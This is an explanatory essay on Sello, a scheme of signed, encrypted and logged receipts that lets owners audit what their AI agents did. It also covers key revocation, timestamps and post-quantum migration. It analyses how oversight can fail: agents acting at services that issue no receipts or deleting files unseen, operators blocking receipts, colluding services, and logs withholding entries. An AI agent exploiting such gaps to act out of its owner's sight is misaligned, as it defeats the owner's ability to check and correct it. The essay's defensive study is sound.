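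As transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* points out, a log can contain lies. In Sello, only Harbour Books can decrypt its receipts, so nobody else can read them to spot a false one.

### Size and speed

A Sello envelope is 467 bytes long, however large the order is, because the record contains only hashes of the order and reply. The header takes 112 bytes, the encrypted record 282, the signature 64 and the formatting 9.

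Figuera timed the reference software on an Apple M2 laptop that was also doing other work. The log was simulated within the same program, so the results exclude network time. In ten runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and about 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. In a typical run, 99 percent of receipts took less than 1.6 milliseconds to create and less than 1.1 milliseconds to verify. Figuera estimates that an owner could verify 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds of processor time.

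A real log would take much longer to respond. Sello's reference log is Rekor, a public log run by Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. According to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*, version 2 takes a few seconds to respond because it processes entries in batches. Lyle Press could answer the agent immediately and submit the receipt in the background. But if its server crashed before submitting the receipt, the order would have no receipt, so the software would need to store unsent receipts and try again.

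### Figuera's comparison with seven other systems

Figuera compares Sello with seven other receipt systems on four properties: the receiving service signs the receipt, the service encrypts it to the owner, the receipt goes into a public log, and the owner can use the token to find it there. By Figuera's count, Sello has all four properties, and Acta, Agent Receipts, Pipelock and Agent Passport System have none. AgentROA has the public log, and Attested Intelligence has a partial one. Signet, the library with the self-asserted "demo-bot" name, has partial encryption.

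The result is unsurprising because Sello's designer made the comparison and the four properties are Sello's design goals. The other systems also address different problems. For example, Acta records policy decisions, so it can include calls that a gateway blocked before any service received them, while Sello can't record those calls.

Figuera gives Signet a "no" for signing by the receiving service, but also writes that since version 0.4 an MCP server can sign its responses with its own key. That should count at least partly under Figuera's definition, so the score looks too low. Signing by the receiver therefore seems to predate Sello, whose main additions are the encryption to an owner's key named in the token and the public log.

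### Actions that leave no receipt

Suppose the agent orders 400 copies from another publisher, Quill House, which doesn't use Sello. Quill House signs no receipt, so the manager finds only the Lyle Press order. An agent that deletes files on the hosting company's machine leaves no receipt either, because it hasn't called an outside service. Figuera calls this the most fundamental limitation of the design. If the log is empty, the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted somewhere else.

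Figuera proposes a heartbeat in reply. The token would name certain services that must issue receipts at a set interval, whether or not the agent has called them. A gap in the heartbeats would suggest that somebody was blocking receipts. The operator might block the heartbeats too, so Figuera proposes sending some directly to the owner. This is only a sketch, with no specification or code. Even if it worked, it wouldn't reveal the order from Quill House, since the heartbeats would come from other services and continue as normal.

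The buyer's mandate offers more protection here. If it names only publishers that issue receipts, Quill House should refuse the order. This works only if the service checks mandates and the action requires one.

### When the service signs a false receipt

Lyle Press is independent of the hosting company, but it has a financial interest in its own sales. It could sign a receipt for an order nobody placed and then bill Harbour Books 480 euros. Sello's threat model focuses on the agent and its operator, and assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

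A service could also sign two receipts for the same order. Figuera tells owners to merge receipts that match on the service's key, the token, the action, both hashes and the time to the nearest second. But Lyle Press chooses the time in the record, so it could date the second receipt a minute later, and an owner following this rule would count two orders.

Figuera suggests countering collusion by comparing receipts from several services. A real purchase might also involve a payment company and a courier, so a receipt from Lyle Press without matching receipts from them would look suspicious. Figuera describes this as an extra layer of defence and doesn't formalise it. It works only if the other companies also use Sello, and it doesn't help when a transaction involves only one service.

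For orders, the agent's own signature is a simpler safeguard. If the agent signs each order with a key that Lyle Press doesn't have, and the receipt contains the hash of that signed order, Lyle Press can't invent an order on its own. Harbour Books can ask Lyle Press for the signed order behind any disputed receipt. Lyle Press's signature on the receipt still protects Harbour Books against the hosting company, but Lyle Press and the hosting company can produce both signatures if they work together.

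### Receipts that the log does not return

An inclusion proof shows that a particular receipt is in the log, but not that the log returned every matching receipt. If Harbour Books has 20 receipts and the log returns ten, all ten pass every check. The cause may be innocent, such as a faulty search index or a receipt that went to a log the manager didn't search. *Transparency Logs* explains that logs in general can't prove they have returned every entry matching a condition, so a careful verifier has to download all the entries.

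Figuera lists three ways to get a complete set:

- **The log signs its answer.** It states that the list includes every match up to a certain number of entries. The signature makes the log answerable for a false statement but doesn't prevent one.
- **The owner downloads the whole log.** The token's hash is in the readable header, so the manager's software can find the shop's receipts without the log's help. If the log received 10 million receipts a day, the envelopes would amount to about 4.7 gigabytes a day, which is manageable for a company but a lot for one bookshop.
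- **The service uses several logs.** One log could then hide a receipt only if all the others hid it too. Since each envelope names its log, Lyle Press would have to sign a separate envelope for each one.

Version 0.1 of Sello provides none of these guarantees. *Transparency Logs* mentions another possibility, a related structure called a verifiable map, which lets a log offer a search service whose results users can verify.

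Rekor doesn't suit these searches well at present. Figuera notes that its search may not cover the token's hash. Version 2 has no search index, though Sigstore plans a separate search service with a verifiable one. Version 2 also no longer accepts the entry type for COSE, the signature format that Sello uses. According to Sigstore's later post *rekor evolution*, version 1 will remain the public default for the foreseeable future. But according to Rekor's documentation, version 1 stores only hashes and the public key for COSE envelopes unless its operator has turned on storage for whole envelopes. Without that storage, Harbour Books could confirm that a receipt it already had was in the log, but couldn't download one it was missing.

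Even outsiders who can't read a log's records can see from the headers which service signed each receipt and which receipts share a token. Marlow Books couldn't see what its rival had ordered, but it could see that one unnamed customer had called Lyle Press 30 times in a week. Anyone with a copy of the token could compute its hash and pick out that customer's receipts. Figuera suggests private information retrieval, a technique for searching a database without revealing the query, as a possible remedy for searches by token. Version 0.1 doesn't include it.

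### Who vouches for the service's key

The manager's software needs Lyle Press's public key to verify a receipt, and Sello gets that key from a registry. The registry is a JSON file that matches each key's identifier to a service and a public key. The registry's operator signs the file, and owners may reuse a copy for up to 24 hours.

Whoever controls the registry can therefore forge receipts from any service. If the hosting company ran it, the company could list its own key as Lyle Press's and sign whatever receipts it liked. The manager has to treat the registry's key as a trust anchor, and should get it from somebody with no role in running the agent.

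Figuera calls the file a stopgap and suggests replacing it by publishing keys in the DNS, setting up a certificate system for services, or issuing short-lived certificates tied to an existing login, as Sigstore does for software developers. Figuera expects to follow Sigstore's approach but defers the choice to version 0.2. Until then, a manager who deals with only a few publishers could enter their keys by hand.

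### Why a service would issue receipts

Figuera wrote in May 2026 that no service had adopted Sello and that none had a reason to. Software packages are available, and a developer can try the whole process on one computer with a command that creates the keys, token, registry and log. This is a useful demonstration, but one person then controls every part that should be independent. Sello's documentation, as of version 0.1.15, lists checking proofs from the live Rekor log and managing real services' identities as future work. Sello's Python package only creates receipts, so an owner needs other tools to read them.

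Figuera describes three possible incentives but doesn't claim to have solved the problem. Regulators could require receipts, payment companies could refuse to settle with services that don't issue them, or customers could pay more to services that do. The EU's AI Act already requires automatic logging for high-risk AI systems, but Sahu points out that it doesn't prescribe a record format that protects against tampering. An operator may be able to comply with logs it signs itself, which gives Lyle Press no reason to change anything.

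Publishers already send order confirmations, so Lyle Press could start more simply by signing each one, including the title, quantity and price. It could email the signed confirmation straight to an address that the manager registered when opening the account. The hosting company couldn't alter the confirmation or stop it from arriving, and the manager wouldn't need to search a log. A public log would also let the manager recover lost receipts and check them against a record that Lyle Press can't change without being noticed, but for a shop with a handful of suppliers, the signed email would provide most of the benefit.

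## Revocation, timestamps and ageing algorithms

The date in a signed confirmation is only the signer's claim, like the name in the impostor's order. Suppose Lyle Press signs its order confirmations, and a thief copies its private key on 1 March. Lyle Press notices and revokes the key from 5 March, so nobody should accept the key from then on. The thief can still sign a confirmation for 400 copies and date it 20 February, when the key was valid.

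A service that sees a request arrive only needs to know whether the key is good now. The manager of Harbour Books, checking old confirmations in April, needs to know whether the key was good when somebody signed them, which requires a date from someone other than the signer.

### Sello's log-time rule

Sello takes the date from the public log. Figuera adds a table of revoked keys and their revocation times to the registry of services. The manager's software rejects a receipt if its key is in the table and the log added the receipt at or after the key's revocation time, regardless of the date inside the receipt.

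| Receipt | Date in the receipt | Log's time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 20 February | 20 February | Accepted |
| Forged and backdated | 20 February | 6 March | Rejected |
| Forged before the revocation | 3 March | 3 March | Accepted, wrongly |
| Genuine but logged late | 4 March | 6 March | Rejected, wrongly |

Moving the revocation time back to 1 March would reject the forgery of 3 March, but also every genuine receipt from those four days, which Lyle Press would then have to sign again with a new key. The case in the last row could occur if Lyle Press's server stored a receipt during an outage and submitted it afterwards.

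A movable revocation time also lets a dishonest signer disown a signature. If Lyle Press regretted an order it had confirmed on 10 February, it could claim that the thief had held the key since the 9th, and the rule would cancel the confirmation. Figuera's table has only one time per key. Ordinary certificate revocation lists can hold two, the date on which the issuer revoked the certificate and an earlier date from which the key may have been compromised. With both, the manager could see that Lyle Press reported the theft only after the dispute began.

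The manager also has to trust the log's clock. A dishonest log operator could give the thief's receipt a false time, but couldn't insert the receipt among entries that others had already checked. If a witness signed the log's root on 21 February and the receipt isn't under that root, a log time of 20 February must be false. Version 2 of Rekor, Sello's reference log, no longer supplies a time, so Sello would have to get it from a separate timestamp service.

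Figuera believes that no current transparency log or agent receipt protocol ties revocation to the log's time. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2001, when the internet standard for trusted timestamps gave the example of proving that somebody signed a message before their certificate was revoked.

### Three ways to end trust in a key

A certificate issuer can publish a **revocation list**, a signed list of the certificates it has cancelled. Verifiers download a new copy periodically, perhaps once a day, so a stolen key keeps working at each verifier until it downloads the updated list. An issuer can shorten the delay by answering queries about single certificates online. Browsers that used such services usually accepted a certificate when no answer came, so an attacker who could block the query could keep using a revoked certificate. Let's Encrypt shut down its query service in August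 2025 and now relies on lists.

An issuer of **short-lived certificates** can let one expire instead of revoking it. If the purchasing agent's certificate lasts an hour, a thief who copies the key can use it for at most an hour, unless the thief can also renew the certificate. Lyle Press doesn't have to look anything up, but the agent has to reach the issuer at least 24 times a day.

The third way is **removal from a directory**. Harbour Books deletes the key from the page where it publishes its keys, and verifiers stop accepting the key when they next fetch the page.

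| Method | How long a stolen key works after the owner reports it | Who needs a working connection |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the verifier gets the next list | The verifier, to the issuer |
| Short-lived certificate | Until the certificate expires | The agent, to the issuer |
| Removal from a directory | Until the verifier fetches the directory again | The verifier, to the owner's website |

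All three involve the same trade-off between limiting the use of stolen keys and tolerating outages. Suppose Lyle Press refuses any key whose status it hasn't confirmed within a set time, T. A stolen key can then keep working for up to T after its removal, but an outage longer than T stops every honest agent that depends on the service. If T is five minutes, a ten-minute failure at Harbour Books' web host blocks its orders. If T is 24 hours, the shop can keep ordering through an overnight outage, but a thief can also use a stolen key for up to a day after its removal.

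Lyle Press could use different values of T for different actions. For example, it could rely on day-old information when agents read the catalogue, but fetch the keys again before accepting an order above 1,000 euros.

### A stolen key under Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth, in which agents sign web requests and publish their keys on a domain, uses directories. Meunier and Major state that their draft defines no revocation, and that removing a compromised key from the directory is the only remedy. The sample directory in the draft tells verifiers that they may keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, or 24 hours. With that setting, a theft could go like this:

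1. On Monday at 08:00, a thief copies the agent's private key.
2. At 08:59, Lyle Press fetches Harbour Books' directory, which still lists the key.
3. At 09:00, Harbour Books discovers the theft and removes the key.
4. Until 08:59 on Tuesday, Lyle Press uses its stored copy and accepts the thief's requests.

Signatures from the stolen key still verify for almost 24 hours after the key is removed, in addition to the time the theft went unnoticed. Harbour Books has no way to warn Lyle Press sooner. Before the theft, it could have set the limit to five minutes, but every verifier would then have to fetch the directory up to 288 times a day.

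Meunier and Major say that short signature lifetimes are the only measure that acts faster. This is true for a stolen signature, which stops working when it expires. Short lifetimes don't help against a stolen key, because the thief can sign each new request with the current time.

When Lyle Press tries to refresh its copy of the directory on Tuesday, it may get a version without the stolen key, or it may get no answer. Meunier and Major require verifiers to replace the old copy when they receive a newer one, but not to remove a stored key just because they get no answer, which isn't evidence that the key was revoked. Otherwise, a failure of Harbour Books' web server would revoke its keys at every publisher at once, and anyone who could take the server offline could shut down the shop's agent.

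But a thief who can block the fetch may be able to keep using a stolen key. The draft sets no maximum for how long a verifier may use an old copy while fetches fail. Lyle Press should set its own limit, perhaps one extra day for catalogue requests and no extra time for orders.

Copies of keys that Lyle Press gets from a third party's list can take longer to correct, depending on how often the publisher updates the list. They also bring back the problem of self-asserted dates. Each copied key needs a directory signature made with the key itself, and if two sources disagree, the one with the later date takes precedence. The draft doesn't allow future dates, but a thief with the private key could sign a directory containing the stolen key and give it today's date. If a careless publisher included it in a list, a verifier could apparently prefer it to the real directory it had fetched that morning.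 Lyle Press can avoid the problem by fetching directories itself.

### Trusted timestamps

A verifier that wants a reliable date but doesn't use a public log can go to a timestamp authority, a service that signs the time at which it received something. Suppose the manager gets a confirmation with the signature σ on 20 February. The manager's software sends the authority a hash of σ, and the authority adds the time t and signs both with its own key, tsk:

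T = Sign(tsk, (H(σ), t))

The authority never sees the order. When Lyle Press later revokes its key with effect from 5 March, the manager can show that σ already existed on 20 February. In March, the thief can't get a timestamp for 20 February unless the authority lies or its clock is wrong.

The timestamp has to cover the signature as well as the order. Otherwise, the thief could put a new signature on the old text and present the old timestamp with it. A timestamp shows only that σ existed by a certain time, so σ could be older than the timestamp. If the manager needs to rule that out, Lyle Press can include in the confirmation a random number that the manager chose that day.

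### Old signatures under a weakened algorithm

A weakness in the algorithm does more damage than a stolen key, because it affects every key of that type. If somebody found a fast way to compute Ed25519 private keys from public ones in 2031, anyone could work out the private key of Harbour Books' agent and sign an order dated 2026. Both the forgeries and the genuine orders from 2026 would verify, and a verifier couldn't tell them apart. Revoking the key wouldn't help, because the forgeries would be dated before the revocation.

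A timestamp from 2026 separates them, as long as the timestamp itself is still secure. If the authority also used Ed25519, a forger could compute its private key too and make false timestamps. The remedy is to get a second timestamp, with a stronger algorithm, before the first one fails. Call the original timestamp T₁. In 2027 an archive sends a second authority a hash of the order, σ and T₁ together, and receives T₂, signed with an algorithm that doesn't share the weakness. Somebody who checks the order in 2035 can reason backwards:

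1. T₂ is valid under an algorithm that is still sound, so the order, σ and T₁ all existed in 2027.
2. Nobody could forge Ed25519 signatures in 2027, so T₁ is genuine and σ existed in 2026.
3. In 2026 the key belonged to Harbour Books' agent and nobody had revoked it, so the order is genuine.

The third step works only if the archive kept the certificate and its revocation status from 2026 and included them in the hash. A 2007 internet standard for long-term archives describes this kind of renewal. If the hash function weakens instead of the signature scheme, the archive has to hash all the original documents again with a new function, because timestamping the old hashes would not protect the documents.

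An archive can renew a million receipts with a single timestamp by arranging them in a hash tree and getting the root timestamped. A transparency log can do much the same by signing its current root with the new algorithm, which covers every entry under that root.

Harbour Books could also sign its old orders again with a new key. This shows that the shop still accepts them, even if nobody obtained a timestamp. But a shop that wants to escape a debt won't sign again, so Lyle Press is safer with timestamps, which don't need the customer's cooperation.

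Encryption can't be renewed in this way, because a later change can't protect copies that people already hold. Sello encrypts receipts with X25519, which uses the same curve as Ed25519 in a different form, and publishes them in a permanent log. If that curve were broken, anyone with a copy of the log could decrypt the receipts and see what type of action each one records, when it took place and whether it succeeded. The order itself appears only as a hash, unless the publisher added details such as the title and quantity.

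### The findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to secure the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they are as old as the algorithms. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said the findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers, and aren't an immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

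The next day, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reported that neither the companies nor the government had identified the affected standards. They also hadn't said whether the weaknesses break those standards or only make them less secure than people thought.

An advisory that the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued on 2 December tells operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately and to record which algorithms they use. It singles out several for attention, including EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519, and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. It still allows P-384 and RSA with 3,072-bit keys for root certificates. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers that 256-bit curves, including Ed25519, are "likely broken or significantly weaker than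 we thought". *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) is less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA-3072, so the same choices would appear in a new advisory with or without a new attack.

The evidence against P-256, another 256-bit curve, is better. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, reports that Chrome will soon reject issuers' certificates that use P-256 but continue to accept those with 2,048-bit RSA keys. Until now, experts rated P-256 as the stronger of the two, so their rating doesn't explain this decision. Garrett, who isn't a cryptographer, thinks it reasonable to suspect Ed25519 as well if the weakness affects elliptic curves in general. RSA may not be safe either. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had been briefed and named both RSA and elliptic curves as things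 to replace.

Signet, Sello and most of the other tools for signing agent actions use Ed25519. Nobody has publicly shown that it is weak, and an impostor has much easier ways to fool Lyle Press. But records that may matter in several years, such as mandates and receipts for large orders, are worth timestamping under a post-quantum algorithm now. The companies aren't publishing exactly when they made their discoveries, and others may have made them earlier. An archive therefore can't be sure when forgery will become possible, or that an old signature was made before anyone could forge it.

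### ML-DSA and its cost

ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, is the natural replacement for Ed25519 and comes in three sizes. Web requests carry signatures as text, using four characters for every three bytes.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Signature in a web request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 88 characters |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 bytes | 2,420 bytes | 3,228 characters |
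| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,412 characters |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 bytes | 4,627 bytes | 6,172 characters |

For a site that receives a million signed requests a day, the signatures would grow from 88 megabytes to 3.2 gigabytes a day, even at the smallest ML-DSA size. Compression hardly helps, because each request has a new signature and the agent must send it in full. Some web servers accept only 8 kilobytes of headers by default, which is enough for one ML-DSA-87 signature but not two. A request can need two if the agent works through a remote browser that adds its own. A Sello receipt would grow from 467 bytes to about 2,800, not counting any change to its encryption.

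Computing time is a smaller problem. In its designers' tests, ML-DSA's predecessor, Dilithium, took about 333,000 processor cycles to sign and 118,000 to verify at the smallest size, or roughly 0.11 and 0.04 milliseconds at 3 gigahertz. Ed25519 originally took 88,000 and 273,000 cycles on an older chip. Verifying is no slower with ML-DSA, but signing takes longer, partly because the algorithm discards unsuitable results and tries again.

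A site can reduce both costs by verifying one signature and then giving the agent a session token for later requests. Meunier and Major warn that a thief can copy such a token, and say it should neither outlast the original signature nor allow more than the signature covered. A session token would suit an agent reading 500 catalogue pages. Orders still need their own signatures, because a session token leaves no signed record of what the agent ordered.

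### Changing algorithms

ML-DSA has also been attacked, but unsuccessfully. By 1 December 2026, Anthropic had released papers on quantum algorithms for structured lattices, the mathematical objects ML-DSA relies on. The joint statement says that this work is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new algorithms gain an advantage only for lattices of extremely large degree, while the standards use degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024. Ryan concludes that ML-DSA isn't broken and that its users don't need to do anything now, but that cryptographers should reassess how strong its keys are.

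Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found with the model Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system was using. Designers of agent software therefore shouldn't assume that the next algorithm will be the last. The NSA also wants operators to be able to switch algorithms again, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

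Valsorda points out that authentication becomes secure only when the verifier no longer accepts any vulnerable trust anchor. If Lyle Press accepts either an Ed25519 key or an ML-DSA key for Harbour Books, an attacker who can break Ed25519 can forge signatures with the old key. Lyle Press therefore has to remove that key, as if somebody had stolen it, along with the old keys of the issuers above it. During the changeover to ML-DSA, Lyle Press could ask agents that support both algorithms to sign each order with both, and then reject any of those orders unless both signatures verify.

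Keys in hardware are harder to replace. Garrett notes that most TPMs (the security chips in many computers) that are more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. An operator with such a chip has to choose between an ML-DSA key in a file that malware could copy and an older type of key that malware can't extract. Garrett estimates that getting a key out of a TPM costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in hardware is still the safer choice, but nobody outside the small group with access to the findings knows that cost.
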